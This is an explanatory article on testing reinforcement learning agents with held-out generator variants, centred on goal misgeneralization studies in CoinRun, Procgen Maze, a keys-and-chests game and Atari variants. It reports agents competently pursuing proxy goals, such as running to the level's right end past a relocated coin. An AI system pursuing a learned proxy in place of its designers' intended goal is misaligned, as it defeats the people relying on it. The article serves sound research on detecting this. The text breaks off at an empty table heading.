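# Held-out generator variants: testing a reinforcement learning agent by changing what training kept fixed

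## What is a held-out generator variant, and what does it test?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward when it does what the designer wants. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. An episode is one run from start to end, and the return is the total reward collected during it.

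An agent trained on one fixed environment tends to memorise it, so designers often write a generator, which is a program that can produce any number of versions of a task, called levels. The generator makes random choices while it builds a level, and a single number, the seed, fixes all of them, so the same seed always yields the same level. Generator parameters are settings that apply to every level, such as how large a maze may be or where the goal may appear. Changing a parameter value, unlike changing the seed, produces levels of a different kind.

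A held-out generator variant is a test set made by changing a generator parameter that training kept fixed. It tests what the agent learned to pursue, because an agent can learn to follow a feature that never changes in training instead of the intended goal, without anyone noticing.

### CoinRun

The standard example is a small platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure overfitting, meaning how much worse agents do on levels they have not practised. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

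CoinRun's generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The game later became one of the 16 in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built for the same purpose in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, the generator also controls the types of platform section, the placement of crates, and the artwork and backgrounds. Neither version varies the position of the coin, which is at the far right of every level.

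A generator doesn't have to do this. Procgen's Ninja, another platform game, also puts its prize (a mushroom) at the end of the level, but Procgen's Maze puts the cheese at a random spot. Which features stay constant is a by-product of how each game was written.

### What fresh levels can and cannot show

Researchers usually test a trained agent on unseen levels made with the same parameter settings as in training. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, then scored each on levels drawn from the same distribution. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. With one of their two main network designs, agents trained on 100 levels scored 99.4 on those levels and 66.6 on unseen ones. Agents trained on 16,000 levels scored 98.0 and 97.8.

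The distance between the two numbers is the generalisation gap. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels}),$$

where $R$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$. A gap of about 33 points at 100 levels means that the agents had learned a lot that worked only on those levels. A gap of 0.3 points at 16,000 levels rules that out. These agents could not have been replaying a stored sequence of jumps for each level, since they did as well on levels they had never met. They had learned to jump chasms and dodge enemies in general.

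They had not necessarily learned to want the coin. Every unseen level in that test had its coin at the far right as well. Write $\theta$ for a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that a policy can expect on it. Then for two equally skilled agents, one heading for the coin and one heading for the right-hand end:

$$\text{position of coin}(\theta) = \text{right end}(\theta) \quad \text{for every training level } \theta$$

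$$\Rightarrow \quad V(\text{reach the coin};\theta) = V(\text{reach the right end};\theta) \quad \text{for every training level } \theta$$

The first line also holds for fresh levels, so the second does too. Adding levels does not help, because the coin is at the far right in every new level as well. The generalisation gap cannot distinguish the two agents either, because it is near zero for both.

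"Reach the coin" is the intended goal here, which the designer has in mind and the reward function rewards. "Reach the right end" is a proxy goal, which earns about the same reward on the training levels. There may be several proxy goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent heading for the tall wall beside the coin would also fit what they saw in CoinRun, and they needed further experiments to distinguish this from simply moving right.

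The word "held-out" can cause confusion. The Procgen paper recommends training on 500 levels and testing on held-out levels, by which it means new levels made from held-out seeds. Kirk and colleagues write that training on the full range of seeds and testing on a few reserved ones "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising" (zero-shot means without any further training on the test levels). They still think this protocol should be the default in the field, since the older habit was to test an agent on the same environment it had trained in.

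### Levels that tell two goals apart

To find out which goal an agent learned, the tester needs levels on which the goals lead to different results. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give this an exact form. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy goal, both written as reward functions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

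$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing, with margin $C$, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. The definition is deliberately one-sided because only distinguishing levels can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy at the goal's expense.

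"At least one" also matters in practice. Suppose someone moves the CoinRun coin from the far right to the middle of a narrow passage that every route must use. An agent running for the right-hand end will still pick it up, so the level doesn't show whether the agent is seeking the coin. If the coin is on a high ledge instead, an agent heading right can pass underneath it, though some routes will still hit the coin by luck. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. This is a goal-blind baseline, the score of a policy that ignores the goal object and reaches it only by accident. A tester should compare an agent's score on moved coins with this baseline rather than with zero.

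Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a change from training to deployment with two proportions, the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training and the share $\beta$ in deployment. They focus mainly on cases where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. CoinRun as published has $\alpha = 0$ for the proxy "reach the right end". A good held-out variant makes $\beta$ as high as the game allows.

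### Levels as points in a space

Kirk and colleagues' framework shows how such a variant relates to other tests. They treat a collection of levels as one large decision problem in which a context, such as a seed, an ID or a list of parameter values, determines each level. The context stays the same throughout an episode and may affect the starting position, the physics, the images the agent sees and the reward. An experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

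When the context is a list of parameter values, each parameter can be an axis, and each level is a point in the resulting space. If the experimenter picks a training range for each parameter separately, the training region is a box. A test level inside the box requires interpolation, and one outside it requires extrapolation along one or more parameters.

Things are different when training ties parameters together. Kirk and colleagues take friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The region is then two line segments that meet at a corner. A test level with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. Friction 0.2 is extrapolation, since training never went that low. But friction 0.5 together with gravity 0.5 is neither of these: the agent has met both values and never met them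 in the same level. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. (They define it by the convex hull of the training region, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. Taken literally, that would be a triangle, and friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 lies outside it. The working idea in their example is the simpler one, familiar values in an unfamiliar combination.)

For CoinRun, one axis of this space is the number of sections, another is the frequency of obstacles, and another is the position of the coin. The training region is wide along the first two and has no width along the third, so it is a flat sheet containing every fresh level the training generator can produce. A held-out variant lies off that sheet. Moving the coin while keeping sections and obstacles in their training ranges is extrapolation along a single factor. Changing only one factor is useful because, if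 the tester also made the levels longer than any in training, a bad score could come from either change.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation as the hardest form of generalisation, especially for factors whose values have no natural order. They see no reason to expect an ordinary reinforcement learning policy to handle entirely unseen values correctly, which could make the test unfair. This is less of a problem in CoinRun, because the coin looks the same and the jumps are the same, so an agent that had learned to go for the coin would need to learn little more to reach it somewhere else. But training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin over the right-hand end, so the choice depended on what was easiest to learn with that network and training algorithm. A failure on the variant is therefore evidence about the training levels as much as about the agent.

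A variant can also change a relation between parameters that training held fixed. In a version of CoinRun, for example, the coin could be at the right end when the background is blue and at the left end when it is green. An agent could then earn full reward in training by going right on blue and left on green, without using the coin's position. The variant would be a blue level with the coin on the left, which combines two familiar values in a new way. Langosco and colleagues built a similar game, in which the agent is rewarded for opening chests and needs keys to open them. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. A fixed relation is easier to overlook than a fixed parameter, because each parameter in the relation still varies when checked on its own.

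### Generators that accept only a seed

Whether a tester can make a held-out variant depends on what the generator lets its user set. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues separate generators that accept only a seed from controllable generators, which let the user directly set parameters such as the friction, the colour scheme or the number of objects. With a seed-only generator, the user picks a number and the program makes every other choice internally. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 rely on seed-only generation for at least part of their variety.

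With a purely seed-only generator, the experimenter's only meaningful decision is how many seeds to train on. Sorting levels can get around this limit for features that vary. For example, a researcher could generate thousands of CoinRun levels, label each by its number of sections, and keep the long ones for testing. But all $2^{32}$ possible CoinRun seeds put the coin at the far right, so testing another position requires changing the generator's code.

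In the published Procgen package, for example, no option controls where the coin goes. According to the package's documentation, PyPI's *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, two options, the lowest seed and the number of levels, "fully specify the set of possible levels". Other options choose a difficulty mode, replace the artwork or centre the view on the character. The documentation tells users who want to change a game to build the package from its source code. It also notes that the code specific to a game often runs to less than 300 lines, so the work is modest. Langosco and colleagues modified the games for all their Procgen tests.

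Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, went further and rewrote the source so that users can set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, from the character's speed to the number of sections in a level. This adds about 10% to the computing time per step. Their version can also report the parameter values behind a randomly generated level, so a tester can verify that a supposedly constant feature is constant. But the examples they list do not include the position of the goal. A controllable generator can vary only the features its programmers made adjustable, and these may not include the one a tester needs to change.

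Kirk and colleagues recommend that future environments combine random generation, for variety, with direct control over the factors a researcher wants to study. Their examples are MiniHack, where a researcher can describe parts of a level in detail and generate the rest randomly, and Obstacle Tower, where the layouts are random and the user controls the visual features.

### Two ways to fail

An agent may score badly on the variant because of goal misgeneralization, where it still acts competently but towards a goal other than the intended one, or because of a capability failure, where it no longer acts competently towards any goal.

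The reward is low in both cases, so the tester has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. In CoinRun this is fairly easy. A character that falls into a chasm or gets stuck against a crate has failed in capability. A character that clears every obstacle, passes the coin and reaches the right-hand end has kept its skills but gone to the wrong place, which is what Langosco and colleagues mostly saw when they moved the coin. They regard this as the more dangerous failure because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

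Research has since moved from single demonstrations towards prediction. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behaviour in environments outside its training distribution can be predicted from its training pipeline alone. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines and tests each agent on more than 250 such environments.

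## What did agents do when the goal was moved?

Langosco and colleagues built four held-out variants from three Procgen games. In all four, the agent moved through the new levels competently, and the goal it pursued depended on a feature that training had kept fixed. The team first described the experiments a year earlier in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), and some details differ between the two papers.

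The agents all had the same design, a small convolutional network, which is a type of neural network suited to images. It took in the current frame of the game and had two outputs, an actor that chose the next action and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trained both. One training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The networks had no memory of earlier frames and learned only from pixels and reward. Unlike a person who picks up CoinRun already knowing that players collect coins, they had to learn from the reward which part of the picture mattered.

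### Direction, location, appearance and quantity

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always to the right. For the test, the team changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the character could reach. The agent still ran to the right-hand end and picked up the coin only when it happened to run into it. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it. "Go right" is an easy proxy goal for a network to learn because the agent can pursue it mostly by repeating a single action.

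Procgen's Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, already varies the position of the cheese, so the team changed the training levels instead of the test levels. They kept the cheese in the top right corner throughout training and used the original game as the test, following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. There, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner. It could not have done this just by moving right, since the route to the corner can first lead left or down. The agent had learned to solve mazes, but only to reach one destination.

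The maze layout makes this a clean test because exactly one route joins any two cells. The generator carves the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects cells without creating loops. A mouse heading for the corner runs into the cheese if it lies on the route, and otherwise has to leave the route to get it. Every level with the cheese off the route is therefore a distinguishing level, and a tester can find these levels by computing the route.

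Position explains both results, so the team also ran a maze test in which position could not help. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line that appeared at random spots, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent could match the colour or the shape of its old goal, but not both. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 test levels. Koch and colleagues describe different objects, with a yellow gem in training and then a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. In their account, the agent also nearly always followed the colour, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

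Neither choice in this test is wrong in itself. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, and only the designer can say which of the two mattered. In Koch and colleagues' version of the test, going for the yellow star would be a mistake if the agent was meant to collect gems. The 89% measures a preference about appearance, and it can be called a failure rate only once someone has stated what the agent was meant to do.

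The last test used keys and chests, a game adapted from Procgen's Heist, and changed the ratio of keys to chests. Opening a chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that collected every key and opened chests as it met them earned close to the maximum reward. With the ratio reversed, half of the keys were useless, yet the agent collected them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top right of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys happens more often than opening chests, and so provides a denser training signal.

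This failure affects reward differently from the others. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing, whereas an agent that collects surplus keys can still open its chests, only later. The training algorithm discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per time step, so a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 10%. The agent loses much more reward when it spends an episode chasing the inventory display. The team reports a much lower average return on the key-rich levels than in training, but the scarcer object limits how many chests any agent can open, so a tester should work out the best possible return on each kind of level before comparing them.

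### Scoring three outcomes instead of one

To tell goal misgeneralization from capability failure in CoinRun, the team recorded what happened in each episode. The agent could collect the coin, it could miss the coin and reach the end of the level (a failure of goal), or it could die or get stuck before doing either (a failure of capability). The three shares add up to one:

$$p_{\text{coin}} + p_{\text{end without coin}} + p_{\text{died or stuck}} = 1.$$

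A tester has to log separately when the character reaches an empty right-hand end, because the game does not react and the episode continues to its time limit. The same scheme works in the first maze test, where the outcomes are reaching the cheese, reaching the corner, or reaching neither.

For comparison, the conference slides by Langosco and colleagues include a plain capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

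If a character jumps over the coin and dies at the next obstacle, the scheme counts the episode as a failure of capability, because the character reached neither the coin nor the end. The share of goal failures therefore tends to understate how often the agent ignored the coin, and more so when more obstacles follow the coin.

Counting outcomes also leaves it to the tester to decide what competent behaviour looks like. Langosco and colleagues tried to calculate this as well, with an existing method that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. In one, the path comes from an agent that has a target cell and mostly takes the best step towards it, with some random steps mixed in. In the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that looks at the cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and maps it to an action, again with some random steps. Averaging over all target cells and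 all amounts of randomness gives the probability of the path under the first explanation, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and averaging over all rules gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If both explanations are equally likely at the outset, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

They tried this on paths in a 20-by-20 grid, scripting the paths to imitate each kind of behaviour instead of taking them from trained networks. A path that led to the goal's old position while the goal was elsewhere scored 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route scored 0.07. The measure separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure, at least on scripted paths. But a path to the goal's true position also scored 0.9999, so the score shows only that the path has some target, and a tester still has to look at where the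 path leads to learn which one. The team adds that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and the CoinRun results come from counting outcomes.

### Why the share of collected coins misleads

The share of levels on which an agent gets the relocated coin is, on its own, weak evidence of whether it learned to seek the coin. An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it on its way across the level, so one that collects half the coins can look as if it half-learned the goal.

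The raw share can also be too low. An agent that does go for the coin may have to climb to a ledge or pass a monster that it would otherwise have avoided, and its score falls if it lacks the skill to get there alive.

Langosco and colleagues corrected for accidental pickups with their goal-blind baseline. The invisible coin stays in the game, so touching it still counts, but nothing in the agent's input depends on where it is. With the same agent on the same kind of level, the effect of seeing the coin is

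$$\Delta = P(\text{coin collected} \mid \text{coin visible}) - P(\text{coin collected} \mid \text{coin invisible}).$$

An agent that ignores the coin has $\Delta = 0$, however many coins it collects.

Even the agent whose coin had never moved during training did somewhat better than a policy that ignored the coin completely, and agents that had met some relocated coins in training did better still. The usual summary, that the agent ignores the coin, is therefore a little too strong. It is still a fair description of where the agent went on most levels, because an agent that mainly pursued the coin would have turned back for it or stopped at it.

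The team also compared the critic's estimate with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is consistent with a small positive $\Delta$ because the critic's estimate guides training but does not choose actions. The actor could react weakly to the coin even if the critic did not react at all.

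### A retest with another baseline

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with their own agent, also trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When tested on 50,000 levels with relocated coins, it got the coin on 59.13% of them.

For comparison, a policy that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin on 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better after 200 million training steps. With so many levels, chance in the choice of levels could account for only a few tenths of a point, so the difference is real for this one agent. The remaining question is what caused it.

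There are two candidates. The trained agent may have reacted to the coin, or it may simply have survived longer, since a character that avoids lava and monsters crosses more of the level and so passes more coins. Write $b$ for the score that the trained agent would get if it could not see the coin. Then

$$59.13 - 55.50 = (b - 55.50) + (59.13 - b),$$

where the first bracket is the effect of skill and the second is the effect of seeing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues did not measure $b$. They argue that skill could plausibly explain the whole difference, and they support this by watching the agent. In one level it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is still on the screen behind it. That is a telling case, because the coin is in the current frame and the agent does not need a memory to find it.

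The invisible coin measures the second bracket directly, because it removes only the sight of the coin and leaves the agent's skill as it is. The policy that only moves right removes both, so the two teams' baselines are not interchangeable. That policy shows how little a raw score of 59% proves, since a program that cannot see scores almost as much. Of the two, only the invisible coin can show whether the trained agent responds to the coin at all, and the small positive effect that Langosco and colleagues found would fit easily within Armstrong's 3.63 points.

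The headline figures also differ because the earlier team charted how often agents failed in each of two ways, while Armstrong and colleagues report a single success rate, which combines all failures in the remaining 40.87%. They acknowledge in a footnote that their score is quite different from the earlier one. They say one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed and considered the new scoring reasonable. The share of accidental pickups also depends on where the tester puts the coins, so the 55.50% applies to this set of relocated coins, not to CoinRun in general.

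Armstrong's group had an interest in the comparison because two of its five members, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, and the paper presents the company's proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), as a solution to the problem. Fortune (2023) covered the result as the company's achievement and quoted Armstrong, its cofounder and chief technology officer, on plans to improve it. An ACE agent first looks at 50 levels with relocated coins, without receiving reward, and forms two hypotheses about whether its earlier reward was for going right or for getting the coin. One version pursues both goals. In the other, a person picks the goal by choosing between images that represent the two hypotheses, and the agent then trains for 100,000 steps on relocated-coin levels with that goal as its reward.

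| Policy | Coin collected | Contact with relocated coins before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only moves right | 55.50% | None |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | None |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | Yes, without reward |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% | Yes, without reward, plus one choice by a person |

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents had practised on the kind of level used in the test. Their higher scores are evidence that an agent can adapt to a variant without new reward, rather than that it can generalise correctly from its original training. Armstrong and colleagues also describe the best score as more than a four-fold improvement, because it is 16.20 points above the baseline and the standard agent's score is 3.63 above it. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline were a skilled agent that ignored the coin and scored 58%, the same two results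 would give a twelve-fold improvement. The 12.57-point difference between the two agents is the better number to quote because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

One of their examples shows another weakness of three-way scoring, which can record a failure caused by the wrong goal as a lack of skill. The standard agent stays on the left of a level because monsters block its way to the right, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin and ends the episode before the monsters arrive. A tester would record the standard agent as stuck, and so as a capability failure, but it could have finished the level with the jumps it already had if it had been heading for the coin.

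### Later agents and other mazes

Other researchers have reproduced the CoinRun result. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a new agent with PPO on ordinary CoinRun and ran it on 1,000 levels from the relocated-coin generator that Langosco's team had released. Their agent also jumped over coins in the middle of a level and continued to the right. The project page *Goal Misgeneralization* has videos, labelled as cherry-picked, of another agent doing the same. Because Trinh's group used the released generator, their retest confirms the behaviour under new training but does not test another way of relocating the coin.

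Researchers tested whether an agent trained with the coin at the far right wall could notice that something was wrong when the coin was moved. The agent could hand control to a second agent, trained on relocated coins, whenever it was uncertain which action to take. It rarely did so when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It did so most often at the far right wall, after it had already made its mistake.

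To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies that chose which of the two agents should act at each step. One helper received the game's image. It switched to the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its network. It switched 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the first agent's network probably does not represent the coin at all.

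The evidence for that is indirect. Many coins in the helpers' training levels lay on ledges, so asking for help at ledges worked whether or not the features contained the coin. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the original experiment, where the agent did slightly better than a coin-blind policy, because an agent cannot react to a coin that its network does not register. Either the features encode the coin too weakly for the helper to have detected it, or the two teams' agents differed. An invisible-coin baseline on Trinh's agent would help settle this.

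Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their own grid-world maze with the cheese in the top left corner, and goal misgeneralization appeared there as well. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports a maze agent that always learned a location and never the features of the goal object, whichever training method was used. The paper offers three possible reasons. A position may be simpler to learn than a visual feature, the goal object may not stand out enough, or the input may describe position more distinctly, as coordinates. The last reason would not explain the Procgen results, where the network received only an image and had to work out positions from it.

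The preference for colour over shape has held up less well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used mazes of 8 by 8 cells and goals that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. After training, each agent faced two objects at a time for 100 episodes per pair, and the experimenters recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Agents trained on a single goal tended to follow its shape more than its colour. Of all the features, crosses attracted agents most strongly and black least.

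The two setups differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. The newer test used many agents instead of one and trained them for 3 million steps instead of 200 million, with different colours and shapes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reran the original test with more than 1,000 agents, also found that the preference can change when only the random seed used in training changes. The 89% comes from one agent and one pair of objects, so it does not establish that such networks favour colour.

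The choices were largely predictable, though. The same 2026 experiments fitted a score to each object for each agent, then tested the scores on pairs of objects left out of the fitting. The scores predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of cases, including pairs with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training. The reward did not require consistent choices between objects, since each agent had learned to reach a single goal at a time. An agent's behaviour on one such variant can therefore help predict its behaviour on others.

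## Does a harder difficulty setting test the same thing?

Usually it does not. A harder setting tests whether an agent's skills hold up, while a variant that moves the goal tests what the agent uses those skills to pursue. Hard CoinRun levels have the coin at the right-hand end, just as easy ones do, so an agent that runs for that end does as well as an equally skilled agent that heads for the coin.

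### What Procgen's modes change

All 16 Procgen games have an easy and a hard mode, and each mode selects a set of generator parameter values at once. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the label describes the distribution of levels, and individual levels within either mode vary a lot in difficulty. For hard mode, they recommend training an agent on 500 levels for 200 million time steps, which takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. For easy mode, they recommend 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours and suits researchers with less computing power.

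Both protocols use test levels from the same mode as the training levels. An agent that trained on hard levels is therefore tested on new levels but not on a held-out variant. Hard mode is a held-out variant only for an agent that trained on easy levels.

Eight of the games also have an exploration mode, which replaces the supply of levels with a single difficult level that the designers picked by hand. A random policy almost never finds the reward there, and the standard PPO agent scored zero in all eight games after 200 million steps. Training and testing use the same level, so this mode doesn't measure generalisation.

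Memory mode makes the world larger. In Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist, it also shows the agent only a small patch of the level around its character, and in CaveFlyer and Jumper the generator no longer removes dead ends. The Procgen paper says six games support this mode but lists seven, including CoinRun. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) trained agents in memory mode and list six games, without CoinRun, in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with no memory would probably get lost in these levels whatever it had learned to look for, so a low score would reveal little about its goal. The package also has an extreme mode, which the Procgen paper does not describe.

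Raw scores from different modes are not directly comparable, because the score that an agent can get without any understanding of the game also changes. Cobbe and colleagues measured this floor by training a policy on masked images, so that it could see nothing. In Maze, the floor is 5 points out of 10 in easy mode and 4 in hard mode. In Jumper, it falls from 3 to 1. They rescale each score $R$ as

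$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the floor and $R_{\max}$ is approximately the best possible score. A maze agent that scores 6 in both modes has a normalised score of 0.20 on easy levels and 0.33 on hard ones. Anyone who trains an agent on easy levels and tests it on hard ones should use each mode's own constants.

CoinRun's floor, the score of a policy that sees nothing, is 5 out of 10 in both difficulty modes. The coin is worth 10 points, so this policy collects it on about half the levels. It can do this because the coin is always in the same direction.

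Tan and colleagues object that the modes are too coarse. They show two easy levels of the same game that differ greatly in difficulty, and an easy level that is harder than a hard one. A test set of hard levels may therefore include many that would have fit in the easy training set, which hides part of the effect the tester is looking for. Because a mode changes many parameters together, a drop in score also cannot be traced to any one of them.

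The C-Procgen package lets a tester change a single parameter instead of the difficulty setting, and run levels with different settings side by side. Its developers acknowledge that having more than 200 adjustable parameters makes experiments harder to set up and compare, and C-Procgen comes with no standard test protocol.

### Why harder levels leave the proxy goal intact

The Procgen paper describes the coin in CoinRun as being at the far right and mentions no exception for any mode. Langosco and colleagues confirmed this for hard mode in their experiment. Their settings list hard mode as the one used in training, so the agents that later ran past relocated coins had practised on hard levels from the start.

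Bayes' rule shows why more hard levels would not have helped the testers either. Suppose a tester is unsure whether an agent heads for the coin or for the right-hand end, and considers both equally skilled. After some test result $x$, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid x)}{P(\text{right end} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{coin})}{P(x \mid \text{right end})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right end})}.$$

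With the coin in its usual place, the first factor on the right is 1 for every possible result, from a terrible score to a perfect one, so the odds don't change.

When the coin is moved, the factor can be far from 1. Suppose an agent that heads for the coin would get it on 90% of levels with a moved coin, and an agent that runs right would get it by accident on 55%. If the agent being tested collects the coin on all ten of ten easy levels, the factor is $(0.90/0.55)^{10}$, or about 138. That is strong evidence that it heads for the coin, which even a million hard levels with the coin in its usual place could not provide.

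A tester can measure an agent's skill and its goal separately, using hard levels with the coin in its usual place for skill and easy levels with the coin moved for the goal. In their chart of CoinRun failures, Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the kind of level used in training and goal failures on levels with relocated coins.

A harder setting sometimes breaks a correlation by accident. In the keys-and-chests game, a setting that added keys and monsters but no chests would make the game harder and also reverse the ratio the agent relied on. A tester who uses a ready-made difficulty setting should therefore check which fixed features and ratios it changes.

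### Changed game modes in Atari

Researchers have run many tests of this kind on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games that has long been a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. Atari games have no level generator, but some have settings that a tester can change after training. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version that supports these settings. This version also has "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action so that the agent cannot rely on replaying an exact sequence.

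The games' makers wrote the modes for the original console to entertain human players. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, see this as an advantage because no AI researcher designed the modes to make a particular point. Together, 48 games have 414 combinations of mode and difficulty.

Farebrother and colleagues trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. Each agent trained on the default version of one of four games for 50 million frames, then played changed versions without further training. Each score is an average over five training runs. For comparison, the researchers also trained new agents directly on each changed version and scored a policy that always takes whichever single action works best.

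| Game and change | Default version | Changed version | Trained on the changed version | Best single action on the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero, start at a later level | 9,034.4 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
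| Space Invaders, moving shields | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |

The last two columns are needed to interpret the scores in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. When cars vary their speed, an agent trained on that version scores 29.9, so the network can learn the task, and the transferred agent's 15.8 is a failure to generalise. On the busier road, even an agent trained there from the start scores no better than a policy that always takes the same action. That version is too hard for this algorithm to learn within 50 million frames, so a low score on it is almost no evidence of how well the transferred agent generalises.

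In every version of Freeway, the chicken earns its reward at the top of the screen, so an agent that had learned "go to the top" would be pursuing the right goal in all of them. The low scores are evidence of lost skill. Farebrother and colleagues tested the agent every 500,000 frames during training. On the busier road, its score first rose and then fell as it became more specialised in the default version.

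They also tried regularization, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They randomly switched off parts of the network during training and penalized large weights. The score rose from 0.2 to 5.8 on the busier road and from 15.8 to 20.6 on the road with varying speeds. But 5.8 is close to the 5.0 that a single repeated action earns, so the gain on the busier road may mean only that the agent had gone back to walking straight up.

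### Variants that are easier for people

When an agent fails a harder version of a game, it may have learned the wrong thing, or the task may have become too difficult. A research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt therefore built variants that a person should find no harder than the original game. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) initially provided 50 variants of 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so the program changes the console's memory while the game runs. It can recolour objects, remove enemies or hold something still.

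Pong, a simple form of table tennis, is the group's main example. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The variant removes this cue by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, and letting it move again once the agent has returned the ball.

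The game stores the paddle's position in two memory cells and overwrites one of them at the next step, so the program has to change the other one to move the paddle. It also has to compare the ball's position from one step to the next to know which way the ball is going.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames, with three training runs for each result. They also trained agents on the variants and asked at least three people to play both versions.

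| Variant | Agent, original game | Same agent, variant | Agent trained on the variant | People, original game | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
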